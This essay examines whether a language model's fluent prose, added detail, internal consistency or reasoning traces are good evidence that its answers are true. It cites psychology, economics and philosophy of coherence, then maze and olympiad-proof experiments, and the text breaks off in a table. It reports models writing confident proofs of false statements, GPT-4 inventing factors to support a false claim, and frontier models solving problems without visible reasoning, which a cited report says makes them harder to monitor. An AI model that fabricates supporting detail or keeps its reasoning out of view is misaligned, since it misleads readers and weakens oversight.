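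In this calculation, ease has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it doesn't change the probability that a statement is true from the base rate. Ease becomes informative only when the calculation also includes statements the person has never encountered. Most of these are false, since there are many possible wrong heights for the Great Pyramid, for example. A reviewer of the article supposed that one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of true statements and one in 1,000 false statements feel easy. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, so ease raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%.

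Ease of processing helps people judge truth because speakers have already filtered out most false statements. Reber and Unkelbach point out that speakers generally say what they believe. They also argue that many people repeat the correct height of the pyramid, while mistaken answers are spread over many different heights. They admit exceptions, such as advertising and political campaigns, in which people repeat false claims on purpose.

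### Does the argument cover model text?

Reber and Unkelbach's defence applies to statements that a person has seen before, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Suppose a chatbot gives a minor painter's date of birth as 14 March 1871. The sentence is easy to read because the reader has seen thousands like it, even if none mentioned this painter. Reber and Unkelbach doubt that their argument extends to this kind of resemblance. Even if every similar sentence the reader has seen was true, the new one could easily be false.

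The defence also requires most of the statements to be true, and whether they are depends on the model and the question. A reader who believed every answer Gemini 4 Carbon gave on the Artificial Analysis knowledge test would rarely be wrong, but one who believed every answer Qwen3.5-9B gave when it had to combine several facts from memory would usually be wrong, however easy the answers were to read.

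The filtering is also weaker in language models. A person who has no idea when the painter was born usually won't offer a date, but a model may offer one anyway.

### The cost of writing well

Good writing can also be evidence because it is hard to produce. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how effort can reveal ability that an employer cannot see directly. If a task is easier for able workers, and only they find it worth doing, then having done it is evidence of ability. If the task becomes effortless, everyone will do it, and employers can no longer use it to tell who is able.

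In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea on Freelancer.com, a website where people compete for short programming jobs by sending a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how closely it addressed the particular job. They also used click records to estimate the time spent on each proposal, which averaged about a minute and a half.

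Before language models came into wide use, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get a higher score, and Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern among proposals by the same worker. Among hired workers, those who scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have noticed this link, since three extra points improved a worker's chance of being hired about as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250.

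In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically. Galdin and Silbert found that, for jobs posted about a year later, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before language models. The AI-written proposals that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Across all proposals from this later period, the score no longer predicted which of the hired workers would earn five stars. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

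Even before language models, though, polish alone seems to have counted for little. Part of the score covered general qualities, including clear English, a professional tone and a mention of relevant skills, which together had no statistically significant value to employers. Employers did value signs that the worker had read the job description. A worker could paste one polished proposal into a hundred applications, so its quality was poor evidence of effort on any one of them.

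Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on the same website and measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job description. After the writing tool arrived, the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters were which. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs, rose by 22%.

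These studies measure the quality of workers rather than the truth of statements, but the reasoning is similar. A detailed, well-informed paragraph about contract law used to be evidence that its author had studied the subject, and people who had studied it were more likely to get it right. A reader who doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote the paragraph can no longer be as confident that the author knows the subject.

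### Scientific papers

In scientific papers written with a model's help, the connection between style and quality seems to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online, often before peer review. They flagged a preprint as model-assisted if the wording of its abstract resembled text written by GPT-3.5. They then scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word.

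Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had been published by a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of model help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among model-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

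They conclude that complex language written by a model often disguises weak research. Alternatively, complexity may partly reflect how much of the text the model wrote, since the model-assisted papers were more complex on average. Authors who leave most of the writing to a model may also take less care over the research. Either way, a reader who took complex prose as a good sign would tend to favour the weaker model-assisted papers.

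The study does not establish that using a model made any paper worse. Kusumegi and colleagues could not reliably detect heavily edited model-written text, and their data end in June 2024. Publication is also only a rough measure of quality, since some published papers have false conclusions.

Complex writing in this study is nearly the opposite of easy-to-process writing, because long words and sentences take more effort to read. So difficult prose was associated with better work in papers that scientists wrote themselves, while Reber and Unkelbach expect easy statements to be true more often. Both can be right, because what a style is evidence of depends on who uses it and why.

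### Detail in testimony

Detail can make a witness more convincing. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) asked mock jurors to read about a lawsuit over a car that had hit a pedestrian, in which the two sides gave conflicting eyewitness accounts. The relative detail of the two accounts affected how credible the jurors found the witnesses and how they divided the blame.

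This effect doesn't always appear. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four studies from 1994 in which minor details had no statistically significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. Detail may not be a good sign of accuracy even in a human witness. In a 1981 study, people who correctly identified a culprit had less accurate memories of peripheral details.

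Detail should still be some evidence of honesty, because someone who saw an accident can describe it from memory, while someone who is making it up has to invent each detail, keep the story consistent and risk being caught. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 80% of honest witnesses give a detailed account but only 20% of those who invent their story do. Detail then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a witness is honest from 0.50 to 0.80. The 1981 result suggests that the real benefit could be much smaller.

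A language model produces a false detail, such as a date, by the same process as a true one and with about the same amount of calculation. It does not have to remember what it has made up, because its earlier words are part of the text it is continuing. It also has no reputation to protect in the way a witness does, although its developer has one. If a model's false answers are detailed as often as its true ones, the presence of detail does not help a reader tell them apart.

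### Longer explanations

Readers respond to detail from language models too. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

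Participants who saw the models' normal explanations gave estimates that separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For the GPT-3.5 answers, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

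This extra confidence was unjustified. Each question appeared about equally often with each length of explanation, so length could not indicate whether the answer was right. The content of the longer explanations did not help readers notice mistakes either. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

The participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. When they answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's explanation, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Experts would probably have done better, but people often consult a chatbot because they are not experts.

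Steyvers and colleagues found that people rated answers as less likely to be correct when they began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at answers whose stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### How well people spot false answers

People can still tell true answers from false ones to some extent when more recent models write them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States rated the accuracy of true and false answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones. Since they saw equal numbers of each and the overall average was 3.5, the true answers must have averaged about 3.9 and the false ones about 3.1. They therefore rated a typical false answer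 near the middle of the scale instead of rejecting it.

Before the experiment, participants answered questions about how much they dislike uncertainty. Those who strongly disliked it rated true answers only about 0.7 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.9 for those who minded it less.

These results may not apply to a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Nahar and colleagues asked the models to write false answers, using the true ones as a guide to keep the topic and format similar. The questions came from TruthfulQA, the collection about common misconceptions, and did not cover obscure topics. Some participants probably knew the right answers already, so part of the 0.8 points may reflect their knowledge rather than anything in the writing.

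Other studies report very different success rates. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging study that recruited 27 people, participants judged 84% of 120 items correctly. They recognised 86% to 91% of each kind of false item, which implies that they were somewhat less accurate on the true ones. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected AI errors with only 55% accuracy, and 44% in complex clinical cases.

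How well people spot errors depends heavily on what they know and what they can check. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* gives the example of an invented reference, which a student can expose by looking it up. Flawed reasoning is harder to catch because the student has to know the subject. Students don't find either kind of error by judging how good the prose is.

### Why the trust persists

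People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false. For one group, the true statements were easy to read and the false ones were hard to read. For the other group, this was reversed. When the second group later judged unfamiliar statements, they were more likely to believe the ones that were harder to read.

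Unlike the participants in that experiment, who knew which of the first statements were false, chatbot users often never find out which answers are false. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those named poor content quality as the main way to recognise them. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

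Readers who catch mainly the clumsy errors will overestimate how many errors are clumsy. Suppose a chatbot gives a reader 100 false answers, 90 well written and 10 clumsy, and the reader notices one in ten of the well-written errors and nine in ten of the clumsy ones. The reader then knows about nine errors of each kind, so half of the known errors are clumsy, although only a tenth of all the errors are. The reader also counts the other 81 well-written errors as correct answers, which makes good writing look even more reliable.

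Readers may also prefer a doubtful answer to none. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated their satisfaction with false answers at about 3 out of 5, although they considered them less accurate than true ones. When the system said it could not answer, satisfaction was only 1.2 to 1.9. If developers train a model on ratings like these, they will reward it for guessing. Admitting ignorance also did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

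Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com who had recently hired for similar work reduced their reliance on well-tailored letters more than inexperienced employers did. They suggest that the experienced employers knew the usual applicants better and so were more aware that the letters had changed. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about an unfamiliar subject has no such experience.

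## Does agreement among the parts of one answer support it?

The sentences of a model's answer often agree with one another, but their agreement usually isn't good evidence that they are true. For example, an answer may give a painter's year of birth, year of death and age at death, and a reader may believe all three because they add up. The same reasoning is often correct for witnesses, but it depends on conditions that philosophers have worked out, and the sentences of a single answer usually don't meet them.

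### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who separately tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence on its own. But a lying or mistaken witness could tell any of a huge number of false stories, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. If the story is true, its truth can explain their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes Lewis's comparison of such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large number, several times in a row.

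Laurence BonJour used the same idea in 1985 to defend a coherence theory of justification, in which a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that fit together well. Such a system is consistent, has many strong inferential links and leaves few anomalies unexplained. Many philosophers had thought that justified beliefs must instead rest on a foundation, such as direct observation, that needs no support from other beliefs.

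An old objection is that two systems can be equally coherent and still contradict each other. The true and false answers about Callisto's orbit are an example, since both orbits obey Kepler's law. BonJour responded by giving a special role to beliefs that occur to people without inference, as when they look at something. He compared these beliefs to witnesses and argued that their agreement makes them credible if they are independent of each other.

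### Eleven possible answers

Suppose a question has eleven possible answers, all equally likely at first. A witness gives the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten wrong ones at random, so each wrong answer has a 4% chance. Three witnesses who have never spoken to each other now give the same answer. The probability of this is 0.6³, or 0.216, if their answer is right. If one of the ten other answers is right, it is only 0.04³, or 0.000064. The probability that the three are right is therefore

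0.216 / (0.216 + 10 × 0.000064) = 0.997

Quoting one witness three times leaves the probability at 0.6, because the quotes would match whether the answer was right or wrong.

Real witnesses are often somewhere in between. Suppose there is some chance that two of the three simply copied the other one, and that otherwise all three answered independently:

| Chance of copying | Probability that the shared answer is right |
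|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 |
| 10% | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.671 |
| 100% | 0.600 |

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that a slight influence of one report on another weakens the support without removing it. The table is consistent with this, but it also shows how much a small suspicion of copying can reduce the support. Independent witnesses of this kind all agree only 22% of the time, while copiers always do, so agreement is a reason to suspect copying. Someone who first put the chance of copying at 10% should raise it to 34% after hearing three identical answers.

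Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few ways to be wrong. If three independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer has only a 77% chance of being right. The chance is the same when there are many possible answers but everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

### Independence and credibility

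Under Olsson's definition, two reports can be independent even if one makes the other more likely, provided it does so only by making what the other says more likely to be true. In his example, Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Peter's report makes it more likely that Helen will mention a gun, because professional criminals often have one. But once we know whether Robert has a gun, Peter's report should not change how likely Helen is to say that he does. If it does, the reports are not independent, perhaps because Peter talked to her.

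Lewis thought that each report also needs some credibility of its own, however slight. BonJour denied this and claimed that Lewis's example proved him wrong. If the reports are independent in Olsson's sense, Lewis was right. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, and a report that is worthless alone has a ratio of 1, so any number of such reports together still has a ratio of 1.

In the example with eleven answers, three witnesses who guess at random will occasionally agree, but the answer they agree on still has only a 1/11 probability of being correct. If each witness is right 20% of the time, which is better than guessing, agreement among three raises the probability to 0.61 and agreement among five raises it to 0.91.

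Olsson also criticises Lewis, who sometimes wrote as if enough agreement would make a story highly probable however little credibility each witness had. The amount of agreement needed depends on that credibility. Three matching reports make the story 0.997 probable with the better witnesses and 0.61 probable with the worse ones, so no one can work out the probability from the agreement without knowing how credible the witnesses are.

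The philosopher Michael Huemer published an early version of the proof against BonJour in 1997 but later decided that the proof does not refute the coherence theory. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Huemer, 2011), he replaces Olsson's kind of independence with a weaker condition. The condition is that, once one witness has made a claim, the other must be more likely to make it too if it is true than if it is false.

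Under this condition, reports that are worthless as evidence alone can be valuable together. Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time, whatever the facts, but their answers always match when the truth is "yes" and always differ when it is "no". One "yes" is no evidence either way, but two prove that the truth is "yes". Unfortunately, two answers of "no" also prove that the truth is "yes". Huemer noticed this kind of problem and avoided it by changing what it means for a report to lack credibility. In his revised version, one witness's claim is no evidence if the other witness does not back it up.

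That revision gives up part of what BonJour wanted. If a report has value when the other witness confirms it and none otherwise, it has some value before anyone hears from the other witness. Huemer still finds the coherence theory implausible.

### Measuring coherence

Even when witnesses are independent and credible, the more coherent of two stories is not always more probable. To compare stories, philosophers have tried to express coherence as a number. One measure that Olsson discusses is the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. Another, from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, is the probability that all are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities.

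Suppose a robbery has ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name Steve, their statements score 1 on the overlap measure and 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10 on Shogenji's. If both say only that it was Steve, Martin or David, the overlap score is still 1, but the score on Shogenji's measure falls to 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3, because agreement on something vague is less striking.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no formula of this general kind can guarantee that greater coherence means greater probability. They compared two sets of three statements, with a separate source for each statement. Before the sources report anything, the probabilities are:

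| Number of false statements | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Let x be the probability that a source makes its statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the statement is true. A small x means a good source. If a₀ to a₃ are the four probabilities in a column, then after all three sources have reported, the probability that everything they said is true is

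a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

With good sources (x = 0.1), this probability is 0.61 for Set A and 0.65 for Set B. With poor sources (x = 0.5), it is 0.17 for Set A and 0.15 for Set B, so the order reverses. Good sources seldom make two errors, so the main danger is a single false statement, which is more common in Set A. Poor sources can easily make two errors, and Set B contains two false statements 70% of the time. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other set will be more probable at one of these two levels of reliability.

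Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a different route in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*. He considered two witnesses who say exactly the same thing, and allowed the initial probability of their claim to vary. Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of the book, lists the theorem's four assumptions:

- each source does better than chance;
- the sources are independent, given the facts;
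- coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations;
- a fair comparison holds fixed everything that can vary independently of coherence.

Huemer doubts that coherence depends only on the statements. An unlikely story becomes more coherent when three witnesses each tell it, but not when one witness tells it three times, even though the statements are the same. He also thinks a fair comparison should hold each statement's initial probability fixed, and argues that Shogenji's measure then passes the test. Olsson objects that those probabilities are part of Shogenji's formula, so fixing them also restricts how much the coherence can vary.

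Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption in their own proof is that any two sets of statements can be ranked by coherence. In *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2005), they replace the single measure of coherence with several components. Other philosophers accept a looser connection between coherence and truth. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more coherent sets of statements were usually more probable, on almost every established measure of coherence. Despite the impossibility results, coherence may therefore still be a useful but fallible guide to truth when separate, credible sources supply the statements.

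### One answer as one witness

Agreement among the parts of a model's answer is more like one witness repeating a story than like several witnesses telling it independently. Because the model continues its own text, later sentences tend to fit earlier ones even when the earlier ones are false. GPT-4, for example, invented factors of 9,677 that fit its false claim that the number was not prime. Lewis had already excluded this kind of coherence as evidence. Olsson reports that he compared it to a novelist's invented plot and to witnesses who had "fudged their stories into agreement".

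Sentences that influence each other can still be evidence if they meet Huemer's weaker condition, which here requires the model to be more likely to write a supporting sentence after a true claim than after a false one. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and it adds a supporting sentence to 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. A supporting sentence then raises the probability that the claim is true only from 60% to 61%. If the model supported 20% of its false claims instead, the probability would rise to 88%.

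These numbers are invented, and the real ones probably vary between models and subjects. The difference is likely to be smallest for obscure facts, because a model with no information about a painter's life can base its next statement on little except what it has already written.

A single answer may combine many independent sources, because a model learns from the writing of millions of people. The painter's year of birth might come from a museum catalogue, the year of death from a newspaper and the age at death from a biography. If the model recalled each of them separately, their agreement would be good evidence. But a model can also calculate the age from the two years, and then all three will agree even if the year of birth is invented. The answer looks the same either way. Asking about each fact in a separate conversation would prevent the model from fitting one to another, though all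 the answers would still depend on the same training.

### The cost of detail

Adding details also gives an answer more chances to be wrong. If an answer contains ten independent details and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). With twenty details, it is about 36%. If the ten details tend to be true or false together, the chance can be higher than 60%, but it can't exceed 95%, the chance that any one of them is true. Coherence can therefore reduce how much each added detail lowers the probability of the whole answer, but it can't make the whole answer more probable than a part of it.

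People often judge a longer story to be more probable than a shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the longer description, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

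Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". When another group saw that version, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.

They also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could have misread the shorter one by comparing it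 with the longer one. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension and so made the story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer who guesses at a motive can likewise make a case more coherent while making it less probable.

The size of the effect depends on the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people in a close repeat of a later experiment about Linda and a man called James, and did not find the effect for James. Paying people for correct answers helps a little. A meta-analysis, *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), estimates that payment multiplies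 the odds of a correct answer by 1.4.

None of these experiments used answers from a language model. But the participants studied by Steyvers and colleagues made a similar mistake when they trusted longer explanations more, even though those explanations were not right more often.

### When an extra detail helps

An extra detail can make a story more probable if it comes with new evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin.

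Suppose that Tweety lives in a zoo where one animal in a hundred is a penguin and the rest are flying birds or flightless mammals, and that each person's statement has an independent 90% chance of being right. Given only Jane's and Carl's statements, the probability that both are right is 8%. Once Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are right is 45%. The longer story is more probable because Rick would have been much less likely to say "penguin" if Tweety were something else.

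If Carl himself had added that Tweety is a penguin to reconcile his statement with Jane's, the visitor would have learned nothing new about Tweety. Similarly, once a language model has written that Tweety is a bird and cannot fly, it is likely to add that Tweety is a penguin, whether or not that is true.

### Separate routes to the facts

Agreement among the parts of an answer supports them when each part was derived from the facts independently of the others. An astronomer can find Callisto's distance from Jupiter by measuring an angle through a telescope, and its orbital period by timing its return to the same position. An error in the angle would not cause a matching error in the timing, so if the two results satisfy Kepler's third law, that is evidence for both.

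The figures in the false answer about Callisto also satisfy the law, but its period is just the one that fits the invented distance. A reader can check the answer independently by looking up the real period in an astronomical table, which gives 16.7 days. With that period and the false answer's distance, R³/T² is about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, half the value for Jupiter's other large moons, so the distance and the period cannot both be right.

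A model that searches the web can also combine separate sources in one answer. If it finds the painter's year of birth in a parish register and the age at death in a newspaper, their agreement is good evidence, as long as the newspaper did not use the register. Two articles based on the same press release count as one source, however many details they share. The model may also adjust its summary of one document to fit the other, so a reader who wants to rely on the agreement has to read both.

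## Does a convincing chain of reasoning show that the answer is right?

A chain of reasoning shows that an answer is right only if someone checks the steps, or if the text contains something that settles the question by itself, such as the factors of a number. Many current models write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the answer. A trace can look sound when the answer is wrong, and a right answer can follow a trace full of mistakes.

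### Right answers after wrong steps

Reasoning in English is hard to grade because it is often ambiguous and can run to dozens of pages. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch to find a route through a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log of a standard search method called A* and a correct route. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and takes the one with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the number of steps so far plus the distance to the goal ignoring walls. The log records when A* adds a cell to the list and when it finishes with one.

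After training, the models wrote their own logs and routes for new mazes. A checking program replayed each log and rejected it if, for example, it went through a wall or led to a different route from the one in the answer. A log that passes this check guarantees a correct route, but many correct routes followed a log that failed. For a model trained and tested on cave-like mazes with open spaces and loops, 19% of the correct routes came with an invalid log. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data, the model solved only 16%, and about half of those correct routes had invalid logs.

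Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the logs, so that each training maze came with the log of a different maze. They also gave the models further training that rewarded correct routes and ignored the logs:

| Mazes | Logs in training | Correct routes | Valid logs among these | Correct routes after further training | Valid logs among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Right maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
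| Without loops | Wrong maze | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Right maze | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Wrong maze | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The models that learned from the wrong logs found more correct routes than the others, although none of the logs they produced was valid. Training on logs still helped, since a model trained without them solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes. The researchers suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training text, whatever it means. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped logs grew.

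A long trace did not prove careful work either. On mazes like those in training, a model's traces were longer when the maze needed more searching, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On cave-like mazes, which it had not trained on, the correlation was only 0.02.

These tiny models wrote in a rigid code, so the percentages do not carry over to a chatbot's English. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they further trained a ready-made model, Qwen3 8B, on the same material. *Position* (2025), by the same group, warns against treating such text as a record of thinking. The maze experiments support a narrower conclusion, that text can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. Sometimes there is no such text to judge. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How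 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so on problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did so only on problems that would take the student at most 6 minutes.

### Proofs in prose

A mathematical proof is supposed to be a chain of reasoning that guarantees its conclusion. In early 2025, models could imitate the form of a proof much better than they could write a correct one. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced competitors graded the proofs for each problem. The best model scored 12.6 out of 42, and seven scored 2 or less.

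The models nearly always wrote that they had solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues mention two attempts in which a model, o3, wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded, so a confident proof from a strong student is some evidence that the proof works. Confident wording in these models' proofs was almost no evidence that they worked. Flawed logic was the most common fault, and some proofs skipped a crucial step as "trivial".

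Petrov and colleagues also had language models grade the proofs, giving them a correct solution and the marking scheme. One of them, o3-mini, gave its highest total, 23.8 points, to a model that had received 1.2 from the human graders. The researchers think this was because that model's solutions were simple and easy for the grader to interpret. o3-mini gave its lowest marks to two models that presented their work chaotically. Presentation seems to have influenced the automatic grader more than correctness did.

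Models have since become very good at olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later study from the same research group, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that a system built from openly available models reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 30 points out of 42. It worked entirely in ordinary language, without proof-checking software. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in a test on the same six problems, where a proof missing an essential step received no points.

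An olympiad asks for proofs of true statements. To test models on false ones, *Beyond Benchmarks* altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the olympiad, and human judges had found its proofs easier to follow than those of other models. Yet it claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95%.

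Even if GPT-5.4 offered a proof of every true statement, the fact that it offered one would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6. For GPT-5.5, the maximum would be about 3.5. A mathematician who finds the faulty step in a proof learns far more than this, but someone who cannot follow the mathematics has little other evidence. The successors to these models may do better.

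### Correct proofs that read badly

First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five AI systems in October 2026 on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. Thirty experts separately scored correctness, exposition and the citing of earlier work. ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every proof from Humanize, a system based on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

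ProofCouncil's writing was much less consistent than its mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four problems but negative average marks on about a third of all the problems. Only one of its ten solutions was incorrect, so most of the badly written ones must have been correct, and anyone choosing between the proofs by style would have rejected correct ones.

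The test also deducted points for wrong proofs and gave zero for a blank, so systems had a reason not to submit doubtful proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Anthropic's Siege, submitted nothing for five of the problems. It got three of the other five right, so even the proofs it chose to submit needed checking.

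Checking them takes a lot of expert time. When OpenAI presented attempts at an earlier set of these problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it wrote that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organisers found some of the solutions sent in for that set nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

Language models can now do part of this work. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 gave the three models it graded almost the same marks as people settled on after review. Other graders were still too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66%, while the reviewed mark was 47%. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the grading error by 14% with a new method, but they describe expert inspection as the main way to verify such proofs.

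### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers can be checked without assessing any reasoning. If someone asks a model whether 8,633 is a prime number, it might reply that it is not, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. The reader can check this with one multiplication, whereas finding the factor 89 by trying the primes in order would take 24 divisions. Mathematicians and computer scientists use the word "certificate" for information that makes an answer easy to check, however hard the answer was to find.

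A false certificate, such as a wrong factorization, fails when checked. A reader with a calculator could reject the factors GPT-4 invented for 9,677 in seconds, without needing to know number theory or how GPT-4 arrived at them.

The true answer, that 9,677 is prime, takes longer to check than a proposed pair of factors. A reader could confirm it by dividing 9,677 by each of the 25 primes below 100 and finding a remainder every time. The model's statement that it has done these divisions would not replace doing them.

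### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 a certificate of this kind settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. At each point, such a map has a Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from its rates of change. If the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed in a small region around that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original map everywhere.

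Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map for which this is false. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture says that the map is reversible. But three different inputs give the same output:

| Input (x, y, z) | First number | Second number | Third number |
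|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
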